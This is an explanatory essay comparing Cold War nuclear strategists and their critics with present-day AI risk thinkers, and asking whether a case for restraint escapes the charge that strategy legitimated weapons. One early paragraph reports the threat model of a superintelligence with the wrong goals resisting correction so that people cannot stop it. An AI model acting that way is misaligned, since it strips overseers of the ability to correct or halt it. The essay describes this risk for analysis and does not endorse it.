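# Nuclear strategy justified weapons, AI risk arguments urge restraint: does the difference hold?

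## The comparison between nuclear strategists and AI risk thinkers

Nuclear strategists were analysts, most of them civilians, who from the late 1940s developed theories of nuclear war and how to prevent it. Many worked at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that began as a US Air Force project. More recently, AI risk thinkers have argued that advanced artificial intelligence could cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, and have proposed what people should do in response. Both groups rely on abstract argument because the disasters they study have never happened.

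Critics of the nuclear strategists called them "defense intellectuals" and said their arguments provided reasons to build more weapons. AI risk thinkers mostly recommend restraint: building less, later, more slowly or not at all. Their defenders can therefore say that the old criticism does not apply to them. Others reply that warnings about AI have in practice helped speed up its development.

### What the strategists argued

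Bernard Brodie, a Yale professor specialising in naval theory, turned to nuclear weapons within days of the bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945. In 1946 he wrote that the military had until then existed mainly to win wars, but that "from now on its chief purpose must be to avert them." Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Brodie and the Bomb* credits him with the first clear statement of nuclear deterrence, the policy of preventing an attack by threatening ruinous retaliation.

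In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Albert Wohlstetter (1958) argued that two nuclear powers would not automatically deter each other, though many people assumed by the late 1950s that they would. A state deters a nuclear attack only if it can absorb one and still retaliate, which is known as second-strike capability. The commentator Richard Rovere had supposed that ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers could deter an enemy with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter answered that even if the bombers stood in blast-resistant shelters at ten separate places, the chance of one of them surviving the attack aimed at it would be about one in a million.

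Wohlstetter listed six hurdles for a retaliatory force. It had to operate safely and affordably in peacetime, survive the attack, receive the order to retaliate, reach enemy territory, penetrate air defences, and destroy its targets despite shelters or evacuation. Losses compound, so a force that kept 80 per cent of its strength at each of the last five hurdles would deliver only about a third of its original strength. He concluded that matching Soviet weapons was the wrong aim, and that deterrence would take continuous, difficult work on how the United States based, protected and controlled its forces.

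Herman Kahn, a RAND physicist, brought such questions to a wide public with *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). The extracts in John Wohlstetter's *Herman Kahn* (2010) show that Kahn distinguished deterring a direct attack on the United States from using strategic threats against other grave provocations, and both from graduated, tit-for-tat responses. He also discussed counterforce, which means aiming nuclear weapons at the enemy's weapons instead of its cities. Counterforce can spare civilians, but weapons that can destroy the other side's arsenal also threaten its second-strike capability. Kahn warned that when both arsenals are vulnerable, a small crisis or an accident could set off a "reciprocal fear of surprise attack" and then a war. One remedy was arms control, which limits weapons to make war less likely or less destructive but does not necessarily abolish them.

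The economist Thomas Schelling treated conflict as bargaining between opponents who share an interest in avoiding the worst outcome. His work supported mutual limits on weapons and also explained how a state might use the threat of violence to get its way. The historian Francis Gavin describes contradictions between these two sides of Schelling's work in *Understanding Schelling's Nuclear Paradigms with Francis J. Gavin* (Texas National Security Review, 2026).

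These four shared a method, strategic rationalism, which treats nuclear conflict as a problem of rational choice and studies it with game theory, systems analysis and scenarios. Its best-known model is the prisoners' dilemma, in which each superpower can build more weapons or stop. Both would be better off if both stopped, but whatever the other does, each does better by building, so both build. American Heritage's *Scientists At War*, an early-1980s history of RAND, argues that this use of game theory gave intellectuals a rationale for accepting the Cold War's assumptions.

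### Why nobody could test the theories

RAND grew out of wartime operational research, which had plenty of data. In 1941, British aircraft dropped depth charges set to explode a hundred feet down, on the assumption that a submarine would have dived that far by the time they fell. The physicist P. M. S. Blackett and his colleagues studied the combat records and found that submarines at that depth were almost impossible to locate, while those caught by surprise were still only about twenty-five feet down. The command changed the depth setting, and American Heritage reports that captured German crews thought the British had a powerful new explosive.

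Nuclear strategists had no such records. The United States had dropped two atomic bombs on Japan, which had no nuclear weapons, and no two nuclear powers had fought a nuclear war. When an Air Force general doubted the advice of Alain Enthoven, a RAND analyst who had moved to the Pentagon, Enthoven pointed out that neither of them had experience of nuclear war: "General, I have fought just as many nuclear wars as you have."

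The matter remains unsettled decades later. Gavin (2019), in *History and the Unanswered Questions of the Nuclear Age*, calls explaining why something did not happen a "methodological nightmare". Deterrence may have prevented a third world war, but there are other credible explanations for the long peace, and some of the worst crises, such as the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, could not have occurred without nuclear weapons. The European Leadership Network's *Reconsidering nuclear deterrence* adds that physicists can measure what a bomb does to buildings and bodies, but nobody can measure a threat's effect on a leader's mind, which determines whether the threat succeeds.

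The strategists knew that some of their numbers were unreliable. Wohlstetter noted that the estimated cost of one missile had risen from about $35,000 in 1949 to about $2 million in 1957, and Kahn wrote that the results of a missile attack were not really predictable by mathematics. Both kept calculating because they thought people who refused to calculate were guessing anyway.

### What AI risk thinkers argue

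The central worry is about superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every domain. Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, shape a system's behaviour through training but cannot reliably confirm that it has acquired the goals they intended. Almost any goal is easier to achieve for a system that stays in operation and controls more resources, so a superintelligence with the wrong goals might resist correction, and people might be unable to stop it. Other versions of the argument stress deliberate misuse, or war between states competing for the technology.

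In 2023 leading AI scientists signed a statement, quoted in *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024), that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories did not have to agree on how large the risk was. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) with Nate Soares, has put the chance of catastrophe at 99.5 per cent, but many others who take the danger seriously would reject that figure. Opponents often call people who take the danger seriously "doomers". According to Palladium's *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, most of them originally called themselves "AI safety" advocates, until groups with concerns smaller than human extinction took over the name.

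None of these estimates is based on the frequency of past disasters. Klyman and Piliero list among the differences between the two technologies that AI "has not yet caused mass deaths". Experiments on existing models provide evidence about parts of the argument, but conclusions about a superintelligence still require extrapolation. AI risk thinkers also have to guess at more than the strategists did, because Brodie and Kahn knew what the weapon did and had to guess how leaders would behave, while a theorist of superintelligence has to guess at both. If governments halted development and no catastrophe followed, it would still be unclear whether the halt had saved everyone or there had been no danger.

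### How scholars use the nuclear analogy

Most comparisons between AI and the bomb set one technology beside the other and leave the two bodies of reasoning alone. Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, surveyed this literature. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and sorted them into four problem areas:

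- the early development and control of a transformative technology, including the failed Baruch Plan of 1946, under which an international body would have taken control of atomic energy;
- international security and strategy;
- international institutions and agreements, with the International Atomic Energy Agency as a frequent and much-criticised model;
- domestic safety regulation, where nuclear power is one of several precedents.

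Hatz mainly finds that the analogy can be useful even where the technologies differ. It supplies concepts for describing strategic competition, examples of what to avoid, and precedents that make it possible to discuss radical proposals. "Superintelligence Strategy", by Hendrycks and colleagues, is one of her examples. It adapts mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which states would deter one another from seeking dominance through superintelligence because each could attack the other's AI infrastructure. Some people who worry about AI have therefore adopted nuclear strategists' ideas, so the comparison between the two groups does not come only from critics.

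Hatz records considerable limits to the comparison: AI has uses throughout the economy, private firms lead its development, software is hard to monitor, and nothing has produced the kind of agreement about danger that followed Hiroshima. Klyman and Piliero conclude that the differences outweigh the similarities. Hatz chose only works that drew on a nuclear case to advise on AI, so her sample probably leans towards scholars who already thought the comparison worth making.

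### The argument from restraint, and the reply

The defence of AI risk reasoning against the old criticism runs as follows:

1. Critics condemned the nuclear strategists' reasoning because it justified building weapons.
2. AI risk reasoning concludes in favour of restraint.
3. Therefore the critics' objection does not carry over to AI risk reasoning.

The third step follows if the critics objected only to the weapons. But if they also objected to numbers that nobody could check, or to a habit of discussing mass death as a technical problem, a case for restraint could have the same faults. *Today's AI Threat*, from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), makes a similar complaint, warning that equating AI with nuclear attack could reproduce the all-or-nothing thinking behind some of the arms race's most dangerous dynamics. The second step also needs qualifying,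 since "Superintelligence Strategy" combines deterrence with measures to strengthen American competitiveness in AI.

Another reply grants that AI risk thinkers recommend restraint but says that their arguments backfire, increasing the activity they warn against. Salon (2024) argues that the loudest "doomers" have been "disproportionately responsible for launching and sustaining the very technological race" that they fear. Critics say, among other things, that fear of AI leads people to found laboratories, that warnings advertise the product, and that talk of decisive power encourages rivals to race. If they are right, and if the real fault of nuclear strategy lay in its results, then AI risk arguments are open to the same criticism, even if they are well intended.

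### Conclusion, use and effect

Both sides of this dispute tend to slide between what an argument concludes, what other people use it to justify, and what it causes.

An argument's conclusion is what it recommends. Wohlstetter concluded that the United States should secure its ability to retaliate and stop treating the contest as a matter of matching weapons. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that nobody should build superintelligence. Readers sometimes disagree about what a text recommends, even though reading it should settle the question. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Great Deterrent Dialogue* (1963) reports that one reviewer of Kahn's *On Thermonuclear War* called it "a moral tract on mass murder", while another writer called him a "disarmamentor".

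Other people can use an argument for purposes that its author never endorsed. *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, a commentary in Air & Space Forces Magazine that reused Wohlstetter's title, invoked him to argue for deterrent strength that was "overwhelming — not marginal". In the AI debate, the signatories of 2023 used the comparison to nuclear weapons to urge caution, but Hatz notes that it also appears in a proposal for a government-led effort akin to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Such use is legitimation, which means supplying reasons that make a policy look justified, whether or not those reasons led to the policy. Legitimation can also support the case against a weapon. An opponent of the B-70 bomber told American Heritage that the case against the aircraft rested mainly on RAND studies.

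An argument's effect is what would not have happened without it. According to American Heritage, Brodie and two colleagues were horrified by their own findings on the hydrogen bomb, but their 1952 RAND briefing helped build political support for the weapon. Salon says that AI "doomers" have done more to accelerate the technology than people who openly want to speed it up.

Claims about effect are the hardest to establish, as the briefing shows. The team had calculated that fifty-five bombs of twenty megatons each would destroy the fifty largest Soviet cities and kill thirty-five million people. Brodie inferred that an exchange of such weapons would be national suicide and that bombing targets inside the Soviet Union no longer served any rational purpose. Few listeners took that in. Many preferred his suggestion that the bomb might stop the Red Army on the battlefield, and Dean Acheson, the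 secretary of state, dropped his opposition to the weapon. But Brodie and his colleagues already believed that the United States had to build it, so the briefing was not a failed plea for restraint. President Truman had also ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to continue in January 1950, two years before the briefing, and it is uncertain how much the briefing added to the programme. Salon's accusation is hard to establish for the same reason, because it requires an estimate of how fast AI would have advanced if nobody had raised the alarm.

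## How nuclear strategy was said to justify weapons

The charge against the nuclear strategists is chiefly one of legitimation. The critics who made it in the early 1960s accepted that generals and manufacturers would have wanted nuclear weapons without any help from professors. They thought the professors had supplied a reason for having so many. Spelled out, the charge has four steps:

1. The armed services and the arms industry already want more weapons.
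2. A small arsenal seems enough to deter an attack, so they need a theory that makes a larger one useful.
3. Analysts who depend on the services for their income supply the theory.
4. The theory then creates requirements of its own, which call for still more weapons.

### Raskin's account

Marcus Raskin, a former member of the White House National Security Council staff, set out most of this in "The Megadeath Intellectuals", published in The New York Review of Books in November 1963. It was a review of *The Arms Debate* by Robert Levine, a RAND economist who had tried to classify the main positions on armaments without taking sides.

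Raskin began by noting that government agencies and foundations financed the university institutes that studied defence. Most of the professors there also worked as consultants to the Defense Department and similar agencies for $50 to $100 a day, and a missile manufacturer might pay them $300. Raskin had read a good deal of their work, both in government and after leaving it, and concluded that the institutes' most important function was "to justify and extend the existence of their employers."

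By his account, until the late 1950s most of the people who made high policy regarded planning for nuclear war as an exercise with no practical consequences. The United States still had many atomic bombs, was producing thermonuclear ones and was developing intercontinental missiles, because the services were naturally inclined to seek faster, stronger and more numerous weapons. He wrote that anyone who knew the facts could see that a relatively small number would deter the Soviet Union. When budget-minded members of the Eisenhower administration began to ask what the spending was for, military and industrial leaders needed a theory on which a country could fight a nuclear war and gain politically from it.

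In Raskin's account, the analysts supplied the justifications that were wanted. Henry Kissinger, then at Harvard, tried in 1957 and 1958 to make a case for "tactical" nuclear warfare. Kahn, Schelling and others followed with theories of controlled counterforce war, which the United States would win by destroying the enemy's forces while sparing its cities. In these theories, a president with an elaborate civil defence programme could also use the forces built for such a war as a threat in negotiations. Raskin pointed out that the cities and the nuclear forces were often next to each other. He quoted George Kistiakowsky, Eisenhower's science adviser, who thought talk of winning a nuclear war misused the language. He also quoted Herbert York, a former head of weapons development at the Pentagon, who saw no technical solution to a contest in which both sides' military power kept rising while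 their security fell.

Raskin thought the strategic literature should be read like a Cadillac advertisement, from which a reader learns little about the car but something about its potential buyers. He also complained that Levine never said how many weapons, and what kinds, each position in the debate would require. This is one of the review's better points, because a theory that doesn't specify how many weapons it requires can be used to justify a request for any number.

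### How counterforce raises the number

Raskin did not explain in detail how a theory could create requirements for more weapons, but counterforce could do so through simple arithmetic. Carol Cohn, who spent a year among American defence analysts in the mid-1980s, reports in *Sex and Death in the Rational World of Defense Intellectuals* (1987) that they assumed it would take two warheads to destroy one missile in its silo.

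Suppose that every missile carries one warhead. A country that wants only to threaten fifty cities needs enough missiles for fifty to survive an attack and reach their targets. The number of cities stays at fifty however many missiles the opponent builds. A country that wants to destroy the opponent's missiles needs two for each one, so it needs 200 if the opponent has 100. If the opponent follows the same rule, it needs 400, and the first country then needs 800. The buildup has no stopping point, because each side would have to own twice as many missiles as the other.

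Real arsenals did not grow by this rule alone. Budgets limited them, and neither side could reliably find the other's submarines, so part of each force was never a counterforce target. Missiles with several warheads also made striking first more attractive and waiting more dangerous, because the analysts calculated that one missile with ten warheads could destroy five silos.

Critics were still making Raskin's argument twenty years later. An essayist in Partisan Review (1983) argued that "defense-minded intellectuals" had encouraged Americans to believe in missile gaps (supposed Soviet leads in missiles) and a general decline of American power, and had helped move strategy from deterring a war towards fighting one. The essayist's example was the MX, a new ten-warhead missile. McGeorge Bundy, formerly President Kennedy's national security adviser, had argued that a weapon meant for deterrence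 must be able to survive an attack, but the MX's designers had built it to destroy Soviet missiles and command posts. That made it look suited to a first strike, which gave the Soviet Union more reason to attack it first.

None of this shows that counterforce theory caused anyone to build weapons. In Raskin's own chronology, the bombs and missile programmes came before the theories, so the theorists could at most have helped prolong or enlarge a build-up already under way.

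### Wohlstetter's reply

Albert Wohlstetter answered Raskin's review in The New York Review of Books on 26 December 1963, calling it "a classic of unabashed ad hominem abuse." He disagreed with Levine on some points but thought his book scrupulously honest.

Wohlstetter's main argument was that a person's income does not determine whether he is right. "Even a devil might state a truth", and the only way to find out is to examine the subject he is talking about. Wohlstetter observed that Marx's boils have no bearing on whether *Capital* is correct. A man may believe something because of his job, or may have looked for a job that suited his beliefs, so the match between them does not show whether the beliefs are true.

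Wohlstetter added that Raskin applied the test selectively. Raskin favoured the group that wanted the United States to take the first steps towards disarmament, and had said that none of its members had ties to the Defense Department or its think tanks. But Levine's list for that group included Jerome Wiesner, who had headed an MIT laboratory that worked under defence contract. The Defense Department had paid Kistiakowsky and York, the two witnesses Raskin quoted with approval, and York had run the nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore. Raskin himself had drawn a government salary while working on disarmament. Wohlstetter wrote that if power, prestige and the approval of the pure also count as pay, it is hard to show that anybody is unpaid. Men with the same paymaster had also disagreed sharply with one another and with him.

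Wohlstetter also disputed Raskin's history, which described the theories of controlled war as a service to the military. Wohlstetter called them "theories of restraint", meaning restraint in fighting, such as not bombing cities, rather than a smaller arsenal. He said analysts had developed them when the dominant military doctrine was massive retaliation, the threat to answer aggression with an all-out nuclear attack. The analysts had worked "in the teeth of official opposition", he said, and the political right, including Senator Barry Goldwater and a former Air Force chief of staff, still attacked them in much the same terms as the radical left. He also claimed that Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, and his young analysts did more to hold down military spending than any of the people Raskin admired.

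Some later evidence supports him on the hostility. In April 1967 a reviewer in The New York Review of Books, who was also critical of the strategists, described a new book by General Nathan Twining, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, as an ill-tempered diatribe against civilian defence analysts. This suggests that if the analysts' job was to please the generals, they did not always succeed.

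Finally, Wohlstetter objected to Raskin's claim that a useful debate could begin only when everyone accepted that the defence establishment was a menace to a free society. He said the participants in such a debate would have agreed on the answers in advance.

Wohlstetter was right on the logical point. But Raskin had also made a claim about what the whole system of sponsorship produced, and the comparison with Marx's boils does not answer it. An agency that pays for many studies can renew the contracts whose conclusions it likes and ignore the rest. The work that reaches the public will then lean one way even if every author is honest. Wohlstetter's history is also incomplete. An administration trying to save money may oppose a theory that a military service would welcome, because the service wants more than the administration will pay for. The official opposition is good evidence that the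 analysts were not writing what officials told them to, but it does not show whether their theories called for fewer weapons or more.

Not every strategist kept to the rule against attacking the opponent's character. In reply to a 1964 article by Bernard Brodie, a correspondent in Worldview's *Morals and Strategy* complained that Brodie had used him to represent a class of idle intellectuals who looked down on mathematical approaches to defence while enjoying the security those approaches helped provide.

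Hedley Bull, a scholar of international relations, wrote the best-known defence of the profession, *Strategic Studies and Its Critics* (1968). He observed that critics had questioned the civilian strategists' methods, their usefulness to society and even their integrity of purpose. He thought some of the attacks too scurrilous to deserve a reply but accepted that others raised "issues of real importance", and he separated complaints about particular strategists or techniques from those aimed at the whole field. His distinctions help to place Raskin, whose complaint was largely about the strategists' integrity, which is a separate question from whether their methods were sound.

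### Green: describing a policy and validating it

The political scientist Philip Green attacked nuclear strategists' methods. In "Social Scientists and Nuclear Deterrence," a 1964 essay in *Dissent*, he examined how they presented a political preference as a scientific finding. He expanded the argument in his book *Deadly Logic* (1966).

Green's main example was Herman Kahn's work on civil defence, which rested on a 1958 RAND study. Kahn wanted to show that the United States could have a form of deterrence that included the ability to strike first, so he had to show that the country could survive the war that might follow. The study depended on assumptions about the size of the attack, the number of dead, the genetic damage to later generations and the state of the economy afterwards. Green found that Kahn hardly ever repeated the same figure, and that his estimates of deaths from a "likely"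 attack ranged from 2 million to 90 million. Kahn followed no principle in choosing his figures, so nobody else could repeat the analysis and check it. Green also quoted Kahn's admission that "we did not look at the interaction among the effects we did study." A city that could cope with fallout, hunger or the loss of its hospitals separately might not cope with all of them at once.

An article from the Hoover Institution defends Kahn on this point. It stresses that he drew on the government's extensive experiments with nuclear weapons, and credits him with showing that "disasters come in very different sizes" and that simple civil defence could reduce casualties by orders of magnitude. Part of his work did therefore rest on measurable quantities, such as blast, heat, radiation and the thickness of shelter walls. But Kahn could not determine by experiment how many missiles the Soviet Union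 would fire, how many people would reach the shelters or whether the survivors could rebuild an economy, and his conclusions depended heavily on all of these. Shuttleworth made this point with a joke in *Closed System*, accepting that enough civil defence would prevent total devastation and adding that a nuclear war on earth would cause very few casualties if everyone moved to the moon.

Green found different problems with game theory, which other strategists relied on. To use it, an analyst must assign each outcome a number for how much each side values it, and Green saw no practical way to do this for national survival. The strategists all agreed that nuclear war is not a zero-sum game, in which one side gains exactly what the other loses, because both sides can lose. But for games that are not zero-sum, the mathematics usually yields a range of possible settlements and no single best move.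 To predict which settlement the players will reach, the analyst needs a full psychological and economic profile of both, which no deterrence theorist had.

Schelling knew about these limits and tried to overcome them with experiments. He would ask two people, separately, to divide $100 into two piles, and they received the money only if their divisions matched. People often agreed without communicating, since an even split was the obvious choice. Schelling suggested that enemies in a limited war might settle in the same way on an equally obvious line, the one between using nuclear weapons and not using them. Green admired the experiments as a study of how people really play games, but he thought them worthless as evidence about the Cold War because the participants shared a culture, had very little at stake and did not hate each other. When the psychologist Morton Deutsch induced something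 like real hostility in similar experiments, he tentatively reached the opposite conclusions to Schelling's.

Green concluded that the strategists had found logical ways of describing the policies they already favoured, "but not of validating" them. Such a description can be consistent, setting out what a first-strike policy would involve and what would have to be true for it to work. Validating the policy also requires showing that those conditions are true. Green thought the strategists had skipped this step but kept the prestige that goes with it, so that a citizen who opposed deterrence appeared to be disputing science rather than, as Green saw it, other people's politics.

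Green suspected some strategists of wanting influence, but his objection to Kahn's figures would stand even if Kahn had worked unpaid. It would also apply to a case for disarmament that rested on invented numbers. Green noticed how little Kahn's conclusion depended on the analysis. Kahn argued that the country should prepare for everything because almost anything might happen in a war, and Green replied that the same premise suggested looking desperately for ways to disarm.

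### Rapoport: making war look normal

Anatol Rapoport, a mathematical biologist who wrote several books on game theory, objected to how nuclear strategists used it. A May 1970 review of his work in The New York Review of Books quotes at length from his *Strategy and Conscience* (1964). Rapoport saw in the strategists' writings a deliberate effort to rehabilitate war "as a normal event among civilized nations", much as it had been in eighteenth-century Europe. He thought game theory served this purpose because it gave strategy a high intellectual tone at a time when people mistook tough-mindedness for maturity. He added that claims that game theory would become to the strategist what physics is to the engineer came from the military profession and its fringes, not from genuine game theorists.

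He also objected on moral and technical grounds. He argued that a form of rationality that leaves out how people feel about the destruction of other people is fatally flawed, and that a theory that appears neutral on the matter contains a hidden moral assumption. His technical objection was that the strategists treated the conflict between the superpowers as a zero-sum game, when it was not one outside an all-out war.

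The technical objection is hard to reconcile with Green's report that all the writers in the field recognised war as a non-zero-sum game, and it does not apply to Schelling, whose work began from the interests that enemies share. Rapoport's own experiments are more useful. He had pairs of people repeatedly play the prisoners' dilemma, the model that seemed to make an arms race rational, for money. After 300 rounds, more than half of the pairs of men had settled into steady cooperation. The stakes were small, so Green's doubts about Schelling's experiments also apply to these, but the results show that the model alone was not proof that an arms race was inevitable. The sympathetic 1970 reviewer noted that game theory contributed nothing to Rapoport's own proposals for Soviet–American relations either.

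The New York Review critic of April 1967 made a similar complaint about Vietnam, writing that the strategists had made certain kinds of war "quite thinkable, and even possible" by describing the conditions for controlled violence. The critic suspected that without the strategists' carefully marked steps of escalation, officials might not have believed they could fight in Vietnam without risking a war with the Soviet Union or China. This concerns the use of force more than the number of nuclear weapons. But it describes another way for a theory to justify an arsenal, because officials who think they can control a war have more reason to prepare for one.

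### Cohn: weapons as the point of reference

Carol Cohn studied how nuclear strategists talked. In the summer of 1984 she and forty-seven other college teachers attended a two-week workshop on nuclear weapons, taught by well-known defence intellectuals. She then stayed for a year at the university's centre for defence technology and arms control, where she went to lectures, interviewed students and learned the professional language. She liked many of the men and wanted to know how such decent people could do this work.

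Much of Cohn's paper concerns euphemism and sexual imagery. Analysts said "collateral damage" for dead civilians and "clean bombs" for weapons that release more of their energy as blast and less as radiation. But Cohn came to think that plainer words would not solve the problem, because the theory behind them was about weapons and had no place for people.

Cohn's best example is a 1985 passage by the columnist Charles Krauthammer. He imagined that both superpowers had given up missiles with several warheads. An attacker would then use up two missiles for each one he destroyed, so a first strike would disarm the attacker and leave him worse off than his victim. Cohn could not at first understand how anyone could write this, since the victim's country would have just suffered perhaps a thousand nuclear explosions while the attacker's was untouched. The statement makes sense only if one counts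 nothing but missiles. Analysts calculated the "incentive" to start a war in the same way, from the number of weapons each side would have left, without asking what political purpose the war might serve.

Cohn describes a habit of thought that leads directly to larger forces. Analysts said that nobody could be certain of Soviet intentions, so the United States had to plan as if the Soviet Union meant to use every weapon it had. When people ask only what an enemy can do, Cohn found, they soon assume that the enemy intends to do it, and then believe they must commit vast resources to preventing the worst case.

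The language also affected what she could say. The men treated her as ignorant or simple-minded when she asked well-informed questions in ordinary English, but talked to her at length when she used their terms. Their vocabulary had no word for peace. The nearest term was "strategic stability", which refers to a balance of weapons. After a while she could discuss nuclear weapons for days without thinking about the people they would burn.

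Cohn's evidence is her own observation of one centre, and her subjects were mostly teaching and analysing, not deciding which weapons to buy. Not all her examples favour more weapons. Krauthammer's imaginary agreement was a form of arms control, and Cohn caught herself growing excited about a new strategic argument for promising never to use nuclear weapons first. She was appalled that the moral reasons no longer seemed enough. She wrote that the process could happen to a "hawk or dove".

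People in the field still read Cohn's paper. In *The Rational World of Defense Intellectuals—Revisited*, Larkin (2025) recalls reading it as a student at Wellesley College in 2016. She now studies technology and international security at the institute whose 1987 conference produced the working-paper version. She uses Cohn's ideas in her research on how strategic narratives form, and considers them highly relevant to what the institute calls "today's new nuclear age". In its introduction to her essay, the institute praises Cohn for revealing how language shapes how strategists act and think.

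Cohn doubted, however, that strategists' theories had much influence on which weapons governments bought. At the start of her paper she says that defence intellectuals create the theory that "informs and legitimates" American nuclear practice, but by the end she has largely withdrawn the claim that it informs practice. She warns that people who learn the language to gain influence assume that officials really use its reasoning to choose weapons, which she believed was "largely an illusion". More often, she thought, the discourse served as a curtain, justifying outcomes that had come about for "utterly different reasons."

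### Kuklick: rationales for political decisions

Cohn offered this as a suggestion, and the historian Bruce Kuklick later reached a similar view after examining records from 1945 to 1975. His *Blind Oracles* (2006) follows three overlapping groups: the scientifically minded experts around RAND, the foreign-policy scholars around Harvard's Kennedy School, and the intellectuals who held high office, such as Bundy and Kissinger. Kuklick found that the men who made the decisions cared least about scientific theories of any kind. The theorists often played a minor part, and at best supplied a rationale for policies that others had adopted for political reasons. Kuklick calls a decision "political" if it was not made on the merits, even if it happened to be a good one.

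Walt Rostow, an MIT economist, became head of policy planning at the State Department at the end of 1961 and wrote a long paper meant to guide national security decisions. McNamara's civilian strategists said it should be "thrown away", and Bundy's deputy called it "bean soup". Bundy thought it foolish to suppose the country had a strategy apart from what the president and the people around him decided.

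The evidence on RAND bears most directly on Raskin's charge. According to Origins' review of *Blind Oracles*, Eisenhower disliked abstract theory and gave RAND's work little weight. Even the Air Force, which had founded RAND, generally ignored its suggestions in the 1950s unless they justified requests for a bigger budget. In a newspaper article, *Presidents often lean on intellectuals for advice*, Kuklick saw no contradiction in saying that intellectuals often gave politicians "fictions" with which to explain their policies to the public and that in some administrations they also had little effect on policy.

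This supports Raskin's claim about legitimation and undermines the stronger claim that the strategists caused the build-up. Johnson's *A Litany of Horrors* makes the stronger claim, maintaining that without RAND both the military-industrial complex and American democracy "would look quite different." Showing this for nuclear weapons would require finding a programme that officials would have cancelled or cut if no analyst had defended it. The Air Force ignored unwelcome advice and used the rest, so RAND does not seem to have determined what it wanted, and it could probably have found other people to write its justifications.

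Kuklick's finding does not rule out all influence. A rationale can matter when a decision is close, and Raskin's budget-minded officials were asking for one. Kuklick also thinks that the experts' role grew in the 1960s, and he blames McNamara and Rostow for forcing their theories onto Vietnam. Raskin's own claim was fairly modest. He said that the specialists had done much to keep outsiders from challenging or partly dismantling the military system, not that they had started the build-up.

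The Air Force tended to pick out the studies it liked, which may also have misled the critics. Outsiders would have heard much more about the RAND work that supported larger budgets than about the advice the generals had set aside.

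## Whether nuclear strategists in fact favoured more weapons

Nuclear strategists disagreed about how many weapons the United States needed. In 1966 an essay from the U.S. Naval Institute sorted writers on the question into eight schools, ranging from pacifists who wanted to give up nuclear weapons at once, even if no other country did, to people who saw communism as the main danger and wanted almost unlimited forces. The schools differed mainly over what the weapons were for. Someone who wanted only to deter a nuclear attack on the United States could accept a small force, while someone who also wanted to protect allies with nuclear threats, or to limit the damage in a war, needed a larger and more varied one. So whether the critics were right depends on the doctrine and the period.

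### The missile gap

The critics' case is strong for the years 1957 to 1961, when many strategists believed that the Soviet Union was about to overtake the United States in long-range missiles. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested its first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. On 7 November a panel of outside advisers presented a secret report to the National Security Council. It became known as the Gaither Report, after the panel's first chairman, H. Rowan Gaither, a lawyer who had helped set up RAND as an independent corporation.

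More than ninety people took part, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the report. The steering committee included a college president, a management consultant and several engineers and executives, but few professional strategists. The committee decided to rely on studies that large research groups had already done.

The Joint Committee on Defense Production reprinted the declassified text, with a sceptical foreword, in *Deterrence and Survival in the Nuclear Age* (1976). The panel calculated that the Soviet economy was just over a third the size of the American one but growing 50% faster. If Soviet military spending kept rising as it had in the 1950s and American spending stayed the same, the Soviet Union might be spending twice as much as the United States within a decade. The panel wrote that it had found no evidence since 1945 to refute the view that Soviet intentions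 were expansionist, which put the burden of proof on anyone who doubted that view. It warned that the threat might become critical in 1959 or early 1960.

The panel's first concern was defensive. National Security Council minutes, put online by the human rights group ICAAD, record a summary by James Killian, the president's new science adviser. He said the panel feared that a surprise attack by Soviet bombers would destroy the American bomber force, and that it proposed a five-part programme to make the force less vulnerable. Killian asked whether the panel's conclusion was valid. However, the panel listed its remedies under the heading "Measures to Secure and Augment Our Deterrent Power". A country can secure its bombers by dispersing or sheltering them, without buying more. The case for augmenting the force depended on how many missiles the Soviet Union was going to have.

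American intelligence agencies disagreed widely about that. The 1960 forecasts below come from the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961). The September 1961 figures come from a joint estimate by the agencies, which the State Department published as *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961).

| Who made the estimate | Soviet ICBMs in 1961 | Soviet ICBMs in mid-1963 |
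|---|---|---|
| Army and Navy, 1960 | 50 | 200 |
| CIA, 1960 | 150 | 400 |
| Air Force, 1960 | 200 | 700 |
| Agencies jointly, September 1961 | 10–25 | 75–125 |
| Air Force, dissenting, September 1961 | about 50 | about 250 |

The Air Force, which operated most of the American weapons at issue, gave the highest figure both times. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave the lowest in 1960. This pattern supports Raskin's suspicion of interested parties, but here those parties were the services, and the strategists mostly took the numbers from them.

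Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, first worked at RAND in the summer of 1958, when the secret forecasts were at their most alarming. In his memoir *The Doomsday Machine* (2017), he recalls colleagues who believed they were working to save the world. They feared that a Soviet missile strike would destroy most American bombers on the ground and leave too few to retaliate, so the Soviet Union could attack or get its way by threatening to. Ellsberg and Enthoven, both in their late twenties, did not join RAND's generous pension plan because they doubted they would live to collect it. When a former teacher accused Ellsberg of selling out, he replied that he would have done the work without pay.

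These men were sincere, which does not fit Raskin's picture of analysts who supplied what their employers wanted. But their sincerity did not correct the forecasts, and it may have made them less inclined to ask who had produced the numbers.

### What the 1961 estimate showed

Ellsberg recalls that the new estimate in 1961 credited the Soviet Union with exactly four ICBMs, all at one site, against about forty American ones. The declassified September estimate gives a range of 10 to 25 launchers, which still put the United States ahead. At the low end, the agencies allowed that the Soviet Union might be able to fire from only a few launchers, at its test range and one other site. Later accounts put the true number at about four, so Ellsberg's figure is probably more accurate than the official one, though it was not the agencies' joint estimate that September.

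Ellsberg thought the small number of Soviet missiles disproved the premise that the Soviet Union was bent on world conquest, as Hitler had been. It could have built many more in the four years since its first test. By not doing so, it had passed up its only chance to acquire a disarming first strike.

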